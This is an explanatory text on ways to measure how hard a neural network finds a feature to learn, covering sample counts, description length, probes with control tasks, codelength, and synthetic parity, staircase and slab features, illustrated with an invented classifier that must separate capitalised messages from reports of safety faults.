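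Counting *examples* takes more runs but gives more information about how much data each goal needs. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) define the measure in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* as the smallest number of examples n for which the expected loss on new data is at most a chosen level ε. They used it to compare representations of the same data, but it works just as well for comparing two goals in one model. The level can also be an accuracy, such as 95%.

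Comparing scores at a fixed number of examples is less reliable, because the ranking can reverse as examples are added. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 examples, the representation from a variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild images) had the lowest loss, 0.70, and features from a network trained on photographs had a loss of 0.88. With 31,936 examples, the autoencoder's representation had the highest loss, 0.13, and the features from the photograph network had a loss of 0.05.

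In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to flag customer messages that report a safety fault, and all of these messages in the training data happen to be in capitals. Before training on this ambiguous data, the company trains the classifier on each goal alone, using training sets of different sizes, and averages the accuracy over five runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training examples | Detects capitals | Detects safety faults |
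|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 53% |
| 200 | 92% | 58% |
| 400 | 98% | 67% |
| 800 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,600 | 99% | 90% |
| 3,200 | 99% | 96% |
| 6,400 | 99% | 99% |

With 6,400 examples the two controls look identical. At a pass mark of 95% they don't. The classifier reaches 95% on capitals somewhere between 200 and 400 examples, and on faults between 1,600 and 3,200. Each row doubles the one before, so a reasonable estimate interpolates on that scale:

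capitals: 200 × 2^(3/6) ≈ 283 examples

faults: 1,600 × 2^(5/6) ≈ 2,851 examples

The safety goal takes about ten times as many examples as the capitals goal. The 95% pass mark is a choice, so the company should try others. The ratio is about 9.5 at 90% and 8 at 99%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the mark here. With only 1,600 labelled messages, the company could not measure how many examples the safety goal needs to reach 95%. Whitney and colleagues recommend reporting a lower bound in such cases, here "more than 1,600 examples", which makes the ratio at least 5.7. If the classifier goes by capitals after ambiguous training, the company has learned little about whether it favours that kind of goal, because capitals were so much easier to learn.

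This table takes 70 training runs. A cheaper measure comes from the log of a single run. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example. They then subtract what the fully trained model would lose on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (total loss on first pass) − n × (final test loss per example)

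The result, in bits, is roughly how much the model had to learn from the data to generalize. If the loss on 1,000 examples totals 300 bits on the first pass and the final test loss is 0.05 bits per example, the excess is 300 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 250 bits. A second goal with a first-pass total of 700 bits and the same final loss has an excess of 650 bits, so it is harder to learn by this measure. The order of the examples affects the total, so the comparison should use the same order for both goals or average over several orders.

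A goal can have a low excess because it is easy or because the model failed to learn it. With random yes-or-no labels, for example, the model's loss stays at about 1 bit per example, and the excess is about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. An unlearned real goal could also look like the easiest one, so the excess measures difficulty only for goals that have already passed their control.

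## Measuring difficulty with probes: control tasks and codelength

Measuring excess description length as Donoway and colleagues do requires training the whole model on each goal. Probes take less compute because the experimenter runs the model only once on a set of labelled inputs and saves the activations at one layer. The model's weights do not change, so the probes for both goals can train on the same saved activations. Whitney and colleagues wrote software that trains enough probes to draw a full learning curve in about two minutes on one GPU.

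A single-goal control, which trains a classifier on safety faults alone, measures how long the classifier takes to learn them by any route, including by building new features. A probe measures only how easily the faults can be read from a layer's activations before that training starts, which is their extractability at that layer.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty

Suppose a probe on the company's message classifier detects capitals with 99% accuracy and safety faults with 97%. The two features may still differ greatly in difficulty, because final accuracy doesn't measure how much data the probe needed to reach it. The ceiling scores of the single-goal controls had the same limitation.

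The score may also depend more on the probe than on the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They trained probes to label words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. A probe with one hidden layer labeled 97.3% of words correctly. The same kind of probe labeled 97.1% correctly using activations from a network with ELMo's word embeddings and an untrained layer on top.

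Small gaps in probe accuracy also depend on the random seed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compared two layers of ELMo on part-of-speech labels. Layer 1 scored higher with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and layer 2 scored higher with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

### The random-label control task

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to measure how well the same probe does on labels that the model cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, the procedure is:

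1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. For each word, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. The word "dog" might get "adverb".
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence around it.
4. Train a probe of the same size, with the same settings and on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

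The result is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Nothing in ELMo's training links "dog" to "adverb", so the probe has to memorize each word's random tag. Each word keeps the same tag because otherwise there would be nothing to memorize, and no probe could beat chance on new text. Even a perfect memorizer would have to guess the tags of words that did not occur in its training data.

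| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags barely changes from row to row, while accuracy on the random tags varies by 22 points. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorize an arbitrary tag for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and about 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty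 on large weights raised it, but only at some settings.

Control tasks still catch errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover an object's colour from the activations of six language models. In every model, the probe's top ten guesses included the correct colour at least 82% of the time, but a control probe with random labels did as well or better. The paper therefore reports that the probes found no colour information.

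Selectivity helps with choosing a probe, but it is little use for ranking two goals. Suppose both goals have yes-or-no labels on the same messages, split evenly. The random-label task is then the same for both, because it depends only on the inputs, the probe and the share of each label. If the control accuracy is 60%, capitals have a selectivity of 99 − 60 = 39 and faults have 97 − 60 = 37. The gap is still two points, so selectivity can't show a difference between the goals that accuracy misses.

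### The control score depends on the model too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can learn the random labels, is not quite true. Instead of training a separate classifier, they turned each probing question into text for GPT-2 to answer and kept GPT-2's weights fixed. For part-of-speech tags, they trained only 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text to steer the model towards the right kind of answer. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers.

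They first tested the methods on GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values, where a method that only reads out what the model has learned should fail. Prompting scored 13.14% on real part-of-speech tags, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe scored 38.84% and the larger probe 47.89%, so both probes had learned much of the task themselves. On the trained GPT-2, prompting was the most accurate of the three, at 94.28%, so by this test it was clearly the most selective method.

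The random-label control gave the opposite ranking:

| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |
| Larger probe | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |

Resetting the model lowered the control score for all three methods, so the score depends on the model as well as the method. For prompting, it fell almost to 6.58%, the score from always guessing the most common random tag. This is probably because a trained model makes words easy to tell apart, and a method that can tell words apart can attach an arbitrary tag to each. The control score therefore reflects how easy it is to identify words as well as how much the probe can memorize.

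Hewitt and Liang had used this dependence themselves in comparing ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe on that layer gains accuracy by using word identity.

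The effect can be large enough to make selectivity negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks probes throughout a model's training. For two tasks about the grammatical links between words, selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint, because the random labels depended only on the word, while the true ones depended more on the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the models were probably learning something about grammar despite the negative scores. In other tasks, which concerned short runs of words, no run in the test set had occurred in the training set. The control probe did worse than a constant guess, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

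A control is therefore informative only about the particular shortcut it blocks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, omits the word-based control on the grounds that a probe in that setting has no link between words and their usual labels to exploit.

### Building controls for a pair of goals

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how to design a control for a specific concern. They copy a language model's internal state at one point in its written reasoning into a second run, where the model must answer immediately, and record whether the answer is correct. They then use a linear probe to predict from the copied state whether the answer will be correct. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's average score over 25 tasks is 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and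 1 is perfect.

Position could explain part of that score. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could infer how far along a state is and predict the success rate at that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

- In the *origin control*, all states at a given position get one fixed random label. They chose the labels to preserve the overall success rate. A probe can do well only by working out where in the reasoning a state comes from.
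- In the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random. A probe can do well only by predicting the rate at each position.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the origin control scored 0.615 on average and the within-position control 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real probe, so position explains only a small part of the score. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive in all 50 combinations of task and model. Against the origin control it was negative in one, Qwen 2.5 7B on a causal judgement task, where the real probe scored close to chance.

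In an experiment with two goals, the rival feature plays the part of position. Suppose the company wants to know how easily its classifier detects safety faults, and has 1,000 labelled messages:

| | Reports a fault | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| In capitals | 400 | 100 |
| Not in capitals | 100 | 400 |

A fault probe reaches 92% on held-out messages. The company then shuffles the fault labels among the messages in capitals, and separately among the rest. Each group keeps its share of faults, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can do no better than calling all messages in capitals faults and no others, which is right 80% of the time. The fault probe's other 12 points must come from something besides capitals. The company can check the capitals probe in the same way, by shuffling the capitals labels among the faults and separately among the other messages.

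If every fault message is in capitals and no other message is, shuffling labels within each group produces control labels identical to the real ones, so selectivity is zero however well the model represents faults. Ambiguous training data has this property, so no probe trained on it can separate the two features. The probes need data in which the features vary independently, such as the full grid of combinations that suits single-goal controls. On an evenly balanced grid, the shuffled control can only score 50%, and knowing one feature doesn't help predict the other.

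The origin control works less well for capitals. There are only two groups, so giving each a random label produces the capitals label, its reverse, or the same label for everything. The control is more useful for features with many values. If the messages concern 50 products, for example, each product can get a random label, and a high control score would mean that a probe can recognize products and might memorize which ones have faults. Putting different products in the training and test sets keeps that memorization from helping on the test set. The control score then falls to about chance, and there is no memorization to subtract.

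*Excess Separability* (2026) probes models for signs that they saw a benchmark's questions during training. Besides a random-label control, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can separate the two sets of questions by their surface differences. The company could likewise train a classifier on word counts and message length alone. If this classifier finds faults as well as the probe does, perhaps because most fault messages contain the word "smoke", then the probe measures how hard it is to spot a few words, and the result may not apply to fault messages phrased differently.

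*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends that probing studies report control-task baselines, use the simplest adequate probe, and repeat the measurement across random seeds and data splits.

### Codelength: counting the bits

Controls help rule out shortcuts, but accuracy still doesn't measure how much effort a probe needs to reach a score. Voita and Titov address this by measuring codelength, the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

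If both parties have a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.04 bits when *p* is 0.97, 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when *p* is 0.01. The sum over a dataset is the probe's usual training loss, measured in bits.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, and a fair count has to include the cost of obtaining it. The *online code* handles this by letting both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive. They agree in advance on the type of probe, its random seed, the training procedure, and a series of block ends t₁, t₂, …, up to the total number of labels n. With K possible labels, the transmission goes as follows:

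1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each. Yes-or-no labels cost 1 bit each.
2. Both sides train a probe on those t₁ labels. They get identical probes because the data, seed and procedure are identical.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode labels t₁ + 1 to t₂, and the receiver decodes them with the same probe.
4. Both sides train a new probe on all t₂ labels, use it for the next block, and continue until every label has arrived.

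The codelength is the sum of these costs:

codelength = t₁ × log₂ K + (loss of probe 1 on block 2) + (loss of probe 2 on block 3) + …

Each loss is the total number of bits for the block. The experimenter only trains the probes and adds up their losses, without sending any labels. Each probe's loss is measured on labels it hasn't yet trained on, so memorizing earlier labels helps only if they help predict new ones. If a probe can learn a feature from a few examples, the loss per label falls early, and most of the labels then take almost no bits. Whitney and colleagues describe the codelength as the area under the curve of loss against the number of examples, from zero to n.

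Donoway and colleagues' measure works on the same principle, but they train the whole model, whereas this method keeps the model frozen and trains a new probe for each block. Neither measure includes a separate term for model size. A large probe that overfits small samples is penalized through higher losses in the early blocks. Exact online coding would need a new probe for every label, which Marty and colleagues call intractable for neural networks. They instead use blocks of exponentially increasing size, because the loss tends to fall with the logarithm of the amount of data.

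### Real tags against random tags

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's random tags and a probe with two hidden layers. They chose that probe because its selectivity was known to be low. In their results, layer 0 is the word embedding, which takes no account of context:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
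|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1 the probe eventually learns most of the random tags, and the two accuracies are less than six points apart. But the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode.

At layer 0, the two measures rank the tasks differently. The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needs nearly twice as many bits to learn the random tags. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here and codelength is right. It is probably fairer to say that they measure different things. A word embedding identifies the word, which fully determines its random tag but not its part of speech, because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. Given enough data, the random tags are therefore more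 predictable from layer 0, but they are also harder to learn, which is what matters when comparing difficulty.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe at layer 0, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of them, while codelength was lower for the real tags in all ten. Across five random seeds, codelength clearly separated layers 1 and 2, while accuracy sometimes reversed their order. Experimenters still have to choose a probe, but the choice seems to affect the conclusion less when they use codelength.

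They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. On another set of part-of-speech data, a probe on layer 1 scored 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, with codelengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. Codelength separated the models less clearly when the probe had to judge whether two phrases refer to the same thing, at 51 kilobits for the trained model and 65 for the random one.

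### The variational code

Another way to count bits is to send the probe itself. In Voita and Titov's *variational code*, the sender transmits the probe's weights first and then uses the probe to send all the labels. Writing out every weight to many decimal places would be very wasteful, so the code treats each weight as uncertain and charges less for weights whose exact value matters little:

codelength = KL(β ‖ α) + average bits needed to send the labels

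Here α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL(β ‖ α) measures how far β is from α. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses this kind of probing, notes that the sum is an upper bound on the description length.

Training the probe to minimize this sum also prunes units it doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The codelengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, close to the online code's 96 and 515. An earlier study on images had found the variational code far less efficient than the online one, and Voita and Titov could only speculate about why the two agreed in their experiments. The online code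 is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and a training schedule. The variational code needs a different kind of probe and a different loss, but it shows which units the probe kept.

### A worked relative codelength

To compare two goals, the experimenter divides the codelength of the spurious feature by that of the target feature. This ratio, the relative codelength, is 1 when the features are equally difficult by this measure and below 1 when the spurious feature is easier. Researchers have measured it for pairs of features in language models.

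The company has 800 messages, each with a yes-or-no label for capitals and another for safety faults, and the features vary independently. It sets the blocks to end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. The first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, since log₂ 2 = 1. After that the costs depend on the probes:

| Labels | Trained on | Capitals, bits per label | Capitals, total | Faults, bits per label | Faults, total |
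|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | | **210** | | **390** |

relative codelength = 210 / 390 ≈ 0.54

The capitals labels need a little over half as many bits as the fault labels, so capitals are considerably easier to extract.

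But 0.54 understates the difference. The first 100 bits are the same for both features and reflect nothing about either one, because no probe has trained yet. Without them the ratio would be 110 / 290 ≈ 0.38. Adding the same amount to both parts of a fraction always moves it towards 1, and the larger the first block, the stronger the pull. Suppose the company uses the same messages and the same probes, but starts training later:

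| Blocks end at | Capitals | Faults | Relative codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 210 bits | 390 bits | 0.54 |
| 200, 400, 800 | 260 bits | 400 bits | 0.65 |
| 400, 800 | 420 bits | 480 bits | 0.88 |

An experimenter could report 0.88 to call the features matched or 0.54 to call them unequal. The ratio also depends on the number of labels. With the original schedule, it is 150 / 190 ≈ 0.79 after 200 labels, 190 / 310 ≈ 0.61 after 400, and 0.54 after all 800. So the experimenter should fix the sample size and block schedule before measuring anything, use them for both features, and report them with the ratio.

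Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of their data and took about 5 of the 96 kilobits for real tags at layer 1, so it hardly affects the result. In the company's example, the first block takes 100 of 210 bits. Small datasets, which are common in experiments of this kind, need more care. A first block of ten messages would reduce the shared codelength, but a probe trained on ten examples may be so unreliable that its loss depends heavily on which ten come first. Averaging over several orders helps here too.

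A ratio of 1 can also be a false match. If neither feature is extractable, both probes stay at about 1 bit per label, both codelengths are about 800 bits, and the ratio is about 1. The report should therefore give the ratio, both codelengths, and the 800 bits needed to encode the labels without a probe.

### Noisy labels and larger samples

More data reduces the first block's distorting effect on the ratio, but it can introduce a different distortion. If annotators got 2% of the fault labels wrong at random, no probe could predict these errors, so even a perfect one would need about 0.14 bits per label. That is about 113 bits over 800 labels and about 14,000 over 100,000. The capitals labels, which a computer can assign without error, add few bits once the probe has learned them. The ratio therefore falls towards 0 as the sample grows, and a reader might conclude that faults are extremely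 hard to extract when the low ratio comes from labelling errors.

Whitney and colleagues prove more generally that if the labels cannot be perfectly predicted from the activations, the codelength grows without limit as examples are added. A ranking by codelength can therefore reverse with more data, as their ranking of digit representations by loss did.

Their alternative, *surplus description length*, counts only the loss above a tolerance that the experimenter chooses. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits per label, the company's calculation becomes:

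capitals: 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1 + 0 = 150 bits

faults: 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.1 = 310 bits

The loss on faults is still above 0.1 when the data runs out, so 310 is a lower bound and the relative figure is at most 0.48. Once both probes' losses have fallen below the tolerance, adding messages would no longer change the relative figure. The first block still contributes equally to both features, and the tolerance is another choice to report.

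Another option is to subtract the final probe's loss on the same labels from the codelength, as excess description length does for a whole model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, for a given learning algorithm and inputs, the remainder is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained network's parameters. The remainder is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the network had to learn, but the bound can be loose, so two features with equal bounds may not be equally difficult.

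### From a codelength to a prediction

A relative codelength applies only to the model, layer and probe used to measure it. In Voita and Titov's results, the codelength of real tags divided by that of random tags is 0.57 at layer 0 of ELMo, 0.19 at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, with the same words and probe.

Whether the ratio predicts which goal a model will adopt is a separate question. The best evidence that codelength matters comes from networks trained from scratch. Marty and colleagues made a training set from their digit images for each feature, shuffling the other features so that only that one was informative. They measured how many bits a network needed to learn each feature alone, and used this to calculate how many images a network trained on all the features together would need before it switched from one feature to another. They then trained such networks on datasets of different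 sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations.

The networks switched gradually where the calculation predicts a sudden change, and the tests covered one family of artificial images. The tests also measured codelength by training whole networks, so the result supports codelength as a measure of difficulty more directly than it supports probes on a frozen model. Extending the result to probes means assuming that a feature that is easy to read from one layer is also easy for further training to use.

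That assumption can fail. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that information is present, and that later layers may never use it. They describe a partial check called amnesic probing. If *w* is the direction in the activations that a linear probe uses to detect capitals, the experimenter removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model was probably using that direction, unless the removal also damaged something else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still detect capitals in another way. The company could remove the capitals direction from its classifier after ambiguous training and check whether the classifier still flags messages in capitals. If it does, the company would have reason to doubt that the layer it probed was the right place to measure difficulty.

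## Building features whose difficulty can be set

Probes and single-goal controls measure the difficulty of features that already exist. If the relative codelength is 0.54, as it was for capitals and safety faults, the company knows the pair is mismatched but has no easy way to fix it. An experimenter who builds both features from scratch can set their difficulty in the code that generates the data. Researchers have done this with strings of bits, continuous signals of adjustable strength, and bands of alternating labels. These features are artificial, but the experimenter knows exactly what they are and can change one property without changing the others.

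### Parity and staircase functions

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, generate strings of +1s and −1s. The target feature is a function that turns some of the positions into a single +1 or −1. The spurious feature does the same with a separate set of positions, and the remaining positions are noise. The label always equals the target feature, and a mixing parameter λ (lambda) sets how often the spurious feature agrees with it. At λ = 0.5 they agree half the time, so the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label. At λ = 1 they always agree, so training is ambiguous. In between, the two features disagree on a share 1 − λ of the examples, which measures the evidence that distinguishes them.

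The difficulty setting is the *degree* d, the number of positions a feature depends on. There are two families of function:

parity = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

staircase = +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_d ≥ 0, otherwise −1

For the bits −1, +1, −1, the parity is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1. The staircase sum is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the staircase feature is −1.

Within a family, features of higher degree are harder to learn, but features of the same degree from different families can differ greatly in difficulty. Knowing all but one of a parity's bits doesn't help predict it, because the last bit decides the answer. In a staircase of degree 3, x₁ alone matches the feature in 75% of strings, and a network that has learned x₁ can improve by adding the other bits. For networks trained by gradient descent, difficulty grows exponentially with degree for parities but only polynomially for staircases.

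Even within the parity family, each increase in degree makes a feature much harder to learn. Qiu and colleagues calculate how strongly the first training step pushes a simple network towards the relevant bits. For a parity of degree d with n inputs in total, this push scales roughly as n^(−(d − 2)/2), so with 101 inputs, going from degree 2 to degree 4 weakens it about a hundredfold.

A staircase of even degree favors +1, because its sum can be zero and the rule turns every zero into +1. A staircase of degree 2 gives +1 for three strings out of four, so a constant guess scores 75%. Some of the experiments in *Complexity Matters* use a staircase target of degree 14, which by the same arithmetic is +1 for about 60% of strings. With an odd degree the sum is never zero and the two values are equally common, so odd degrees give cleaner solo scores.

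### How a spurious feature slows the target

Qiu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on a continuous supply of fresh strings. They counted the epochs (blocks of 10,000 examples) until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the target feature on balanced test strings, or about 97.5% accuracy. Runs with λ = 0.5 served as the baseline.

Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the target more. Stronger correlation also increased the delay, but only a little until λ reached about 0.8, after which the delay grew sharply. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the target substantially slowed learning. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the target perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed training set, the delay led to worse final performance, and many parity runs never came close to learning the target.

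Part of the reason is that a network which has learned the spurious feature makes fewer errors, and errors are what drive further learning. Suppose the network has learned only the spurious feature and gives its prediction the ideal confidence, λ. On the share λ of examples where the prediction is right, the remaining error is 1 − λ. On the other 1 − λ, the error is λ. The push towards the target is then proportional to

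λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without any correlation it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the spurious feature multiplies the push by 4λ(1 − λ):

| λ | Push towards the target, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

The calculation is idealized, since it assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature while the rest has learned nothing. But the last row matters for any ambiguous experiment. When the two features always agree, a network that has fully learned one has no errors left to push it towards the other, so a small head start can determine which feature it learns.

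Two features of exactly equal difficulty would slow each other's learning, because learning one reduces the errors from which the network would learn the other. So if the network learns the target more slowly when a spurious feature is present, that is not evidence that it prefers the spurious feature.

### Amplification, nesting and shortcut bias

Degree changes only in whole steps, whereas continuous features allow finer adjustment. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues start with two numbers for each example, one per feature. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on μ for one label and on −μ for the other, so its sign usually matches the label. The experimenter can then set three properties of each feature:

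- *Predictivity* is how often the sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives 90%.
- *Amplification* multiplies the feature's contribution to the network's 100 inputs. A feature with twice the amplification produces changes twice as large.
- *Nesting* passes the contribution through one or more random network layers first. The more layers there are, the more the trained network has to undo to recover the number.

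When neither feature is perfectly predictive, the best possible classifier uses both, so some reliance on the spurious feature is not a mistake. The researchers therefore measure *shortcut bias* as the reliance in excess of the optimal classifier's. They test the model on 900 points that cover all combinations of the two numbers and compare its answers with the sign of each:

alignment with a feature = |2 × (share of points where the answer matches the feature's sign) − 1|

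reliance = alignment with spurious feature − alignment with target feature

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Suppose a network's answers match the spurious feature at 85% of the points and the target at 65%. Its alignments are 0.7 and 0.3, so its reliance on the spurious feature is 0.4. If the two features are equally predictive, the optimal classifier weighs them equally and has a reliance of 0, so the network's shortcut bias is 0.4. If the spurious feature is less predictive, the optimal classifier gives more weight to the target and might have a reliance of −0.2. The same network would then have a shortcut bias of 0.6.

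When two features were equally predictive (0.9 each), the networks preferred the stronger one. With enough amplification, they preferred a spurious feature even when it was less predictive than the target. In one plotted example, the shortcut bias was 0.53. When the researchers amplified both features equally and nested only the target, the networks preferred the spurious feature, which was easier to recover, though this result rests on three runs per setting instead of ten.

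The researchers also derive how predictivity and amplification trade off in a very wide two-layer nonlinear (ReLU) network. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is 1.282 and 1.036, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than 1.282 / 1.036 ≈ 1.24 times the other's. They prove that amplification creates no such bias in a linear network.

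A simpler dataset in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) seems at first to contradict the linear result. It has one input for the target, which always matches the label, and one for the spurious feature, each with an adjustable strength. The condition for the spurious feature to dominate is

spurious strength × (2 × agreement − 1) > target strength

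A spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the target for the model to learn it faster. If it always agrees, any advantage in strength is enough. This condition compares the gradients on the two inputs when the weights start at zero. In experiments with a linear model, the behaviour changed at the predicted threshold. The proof about linear networks instead concerns the function that a very wide network ends up with. Amplification probably affects the speed of learning in both linear and nonlinear networks, but the final preference mainly in nonlinear ones. This is another reason not to treat faster learning as a preference.

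In images, a feature can also be amplified by making the object that carries it cover more pixels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in each image. The circle's colour was the spurious feature and the square's colour was the target feature. They made the circle up to five times as large as the square and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was less predictive. The vanishing line in the maze experiment is an extreme case, because a feature that covers no pixels has no amplification.

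### Slabs and the number of cuts

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define difficulty by the shape of the boundary between the labels. (This is Harshay Shah, not the Shah who led the 2022 work on goal misgeneralization.) Each feature is a single number. In a *linear* feature, all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, so one cut separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the labels alternate over k bands, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A 5-slab feature, for example, needs four.

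To add noise to a linear feature, the researchers place a fraction p of the examples in a narrow zone around zero, where position does not predict the label. The best accuracy from that feature is then 1 − p/2, or 95% when p is 10%. This lets them vary how well the feature predicts the label separately from the number of cuts.

They detect reliance by shuffling. They replace one feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples and leave the others alone. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network needs that feature, and if shuffling all the other features changes nothing, it uses only that one. In each of these datasets the networks relied on the simplest feature alone:

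| Simplest feature | Other features | What the networks used |
|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 different 5-slabs | The linear feature |
| One 5-slab | 49 different 7-slabs | The 5-slab |
| One noisy linear, 95% predictive | Several 7-slabs, each 100% predictive | The noisy linear feature |
| A handwritten 0 or 1 | A photograph of a car or truck | The digit |

The networks could learn the harder features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature from the slab datasets, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same amount of data. One image network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. On the noisy dataset, the networks stayed at about 95% test accuracy and did not use features that would have given them 100%.

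One of their proofs shows that when a one-hidden-layer network can use either a linear feature or a 3-slab, training favours the linear feature even if it separates the two classes by a much smaller gap than the slab does. The slab's wider gap did not make up for its extra cuts in that setting, so an experimenter who varies both cuts and amplification can't assume that doubling a feature's amplification offsets one more cut in it. The trade-off has to be measured on the network in question.

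### The same function on two sets of inputs

The cleanest way to match difficulty is to use the same function twice, on two separate sets of input positions, such as a 5-bit parity on positions 1–5 and another on positions 6–10. The experimenter then doesn't have to compare the difficulty of different functions. Shah and colleagues built a dataset like this, in which all 50 features are 5-slabs. In the Boolean data, the equivalent is two functions from one family with the same degree and λ = 1.

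Here the match follows from symmetry and needs no measurement:

1. A fully connected network draws its initial weights for every input position from the same distribution.
2. Swapping the two blocks of positions therefore leaves the distribution of possible initial networks unchanged.
3. The blocks carry the same function and predict the label equally well, so swapping them also leaves the distribution of training data unchanged.
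4. Over many runs, the network must therefore favour each block equally often.

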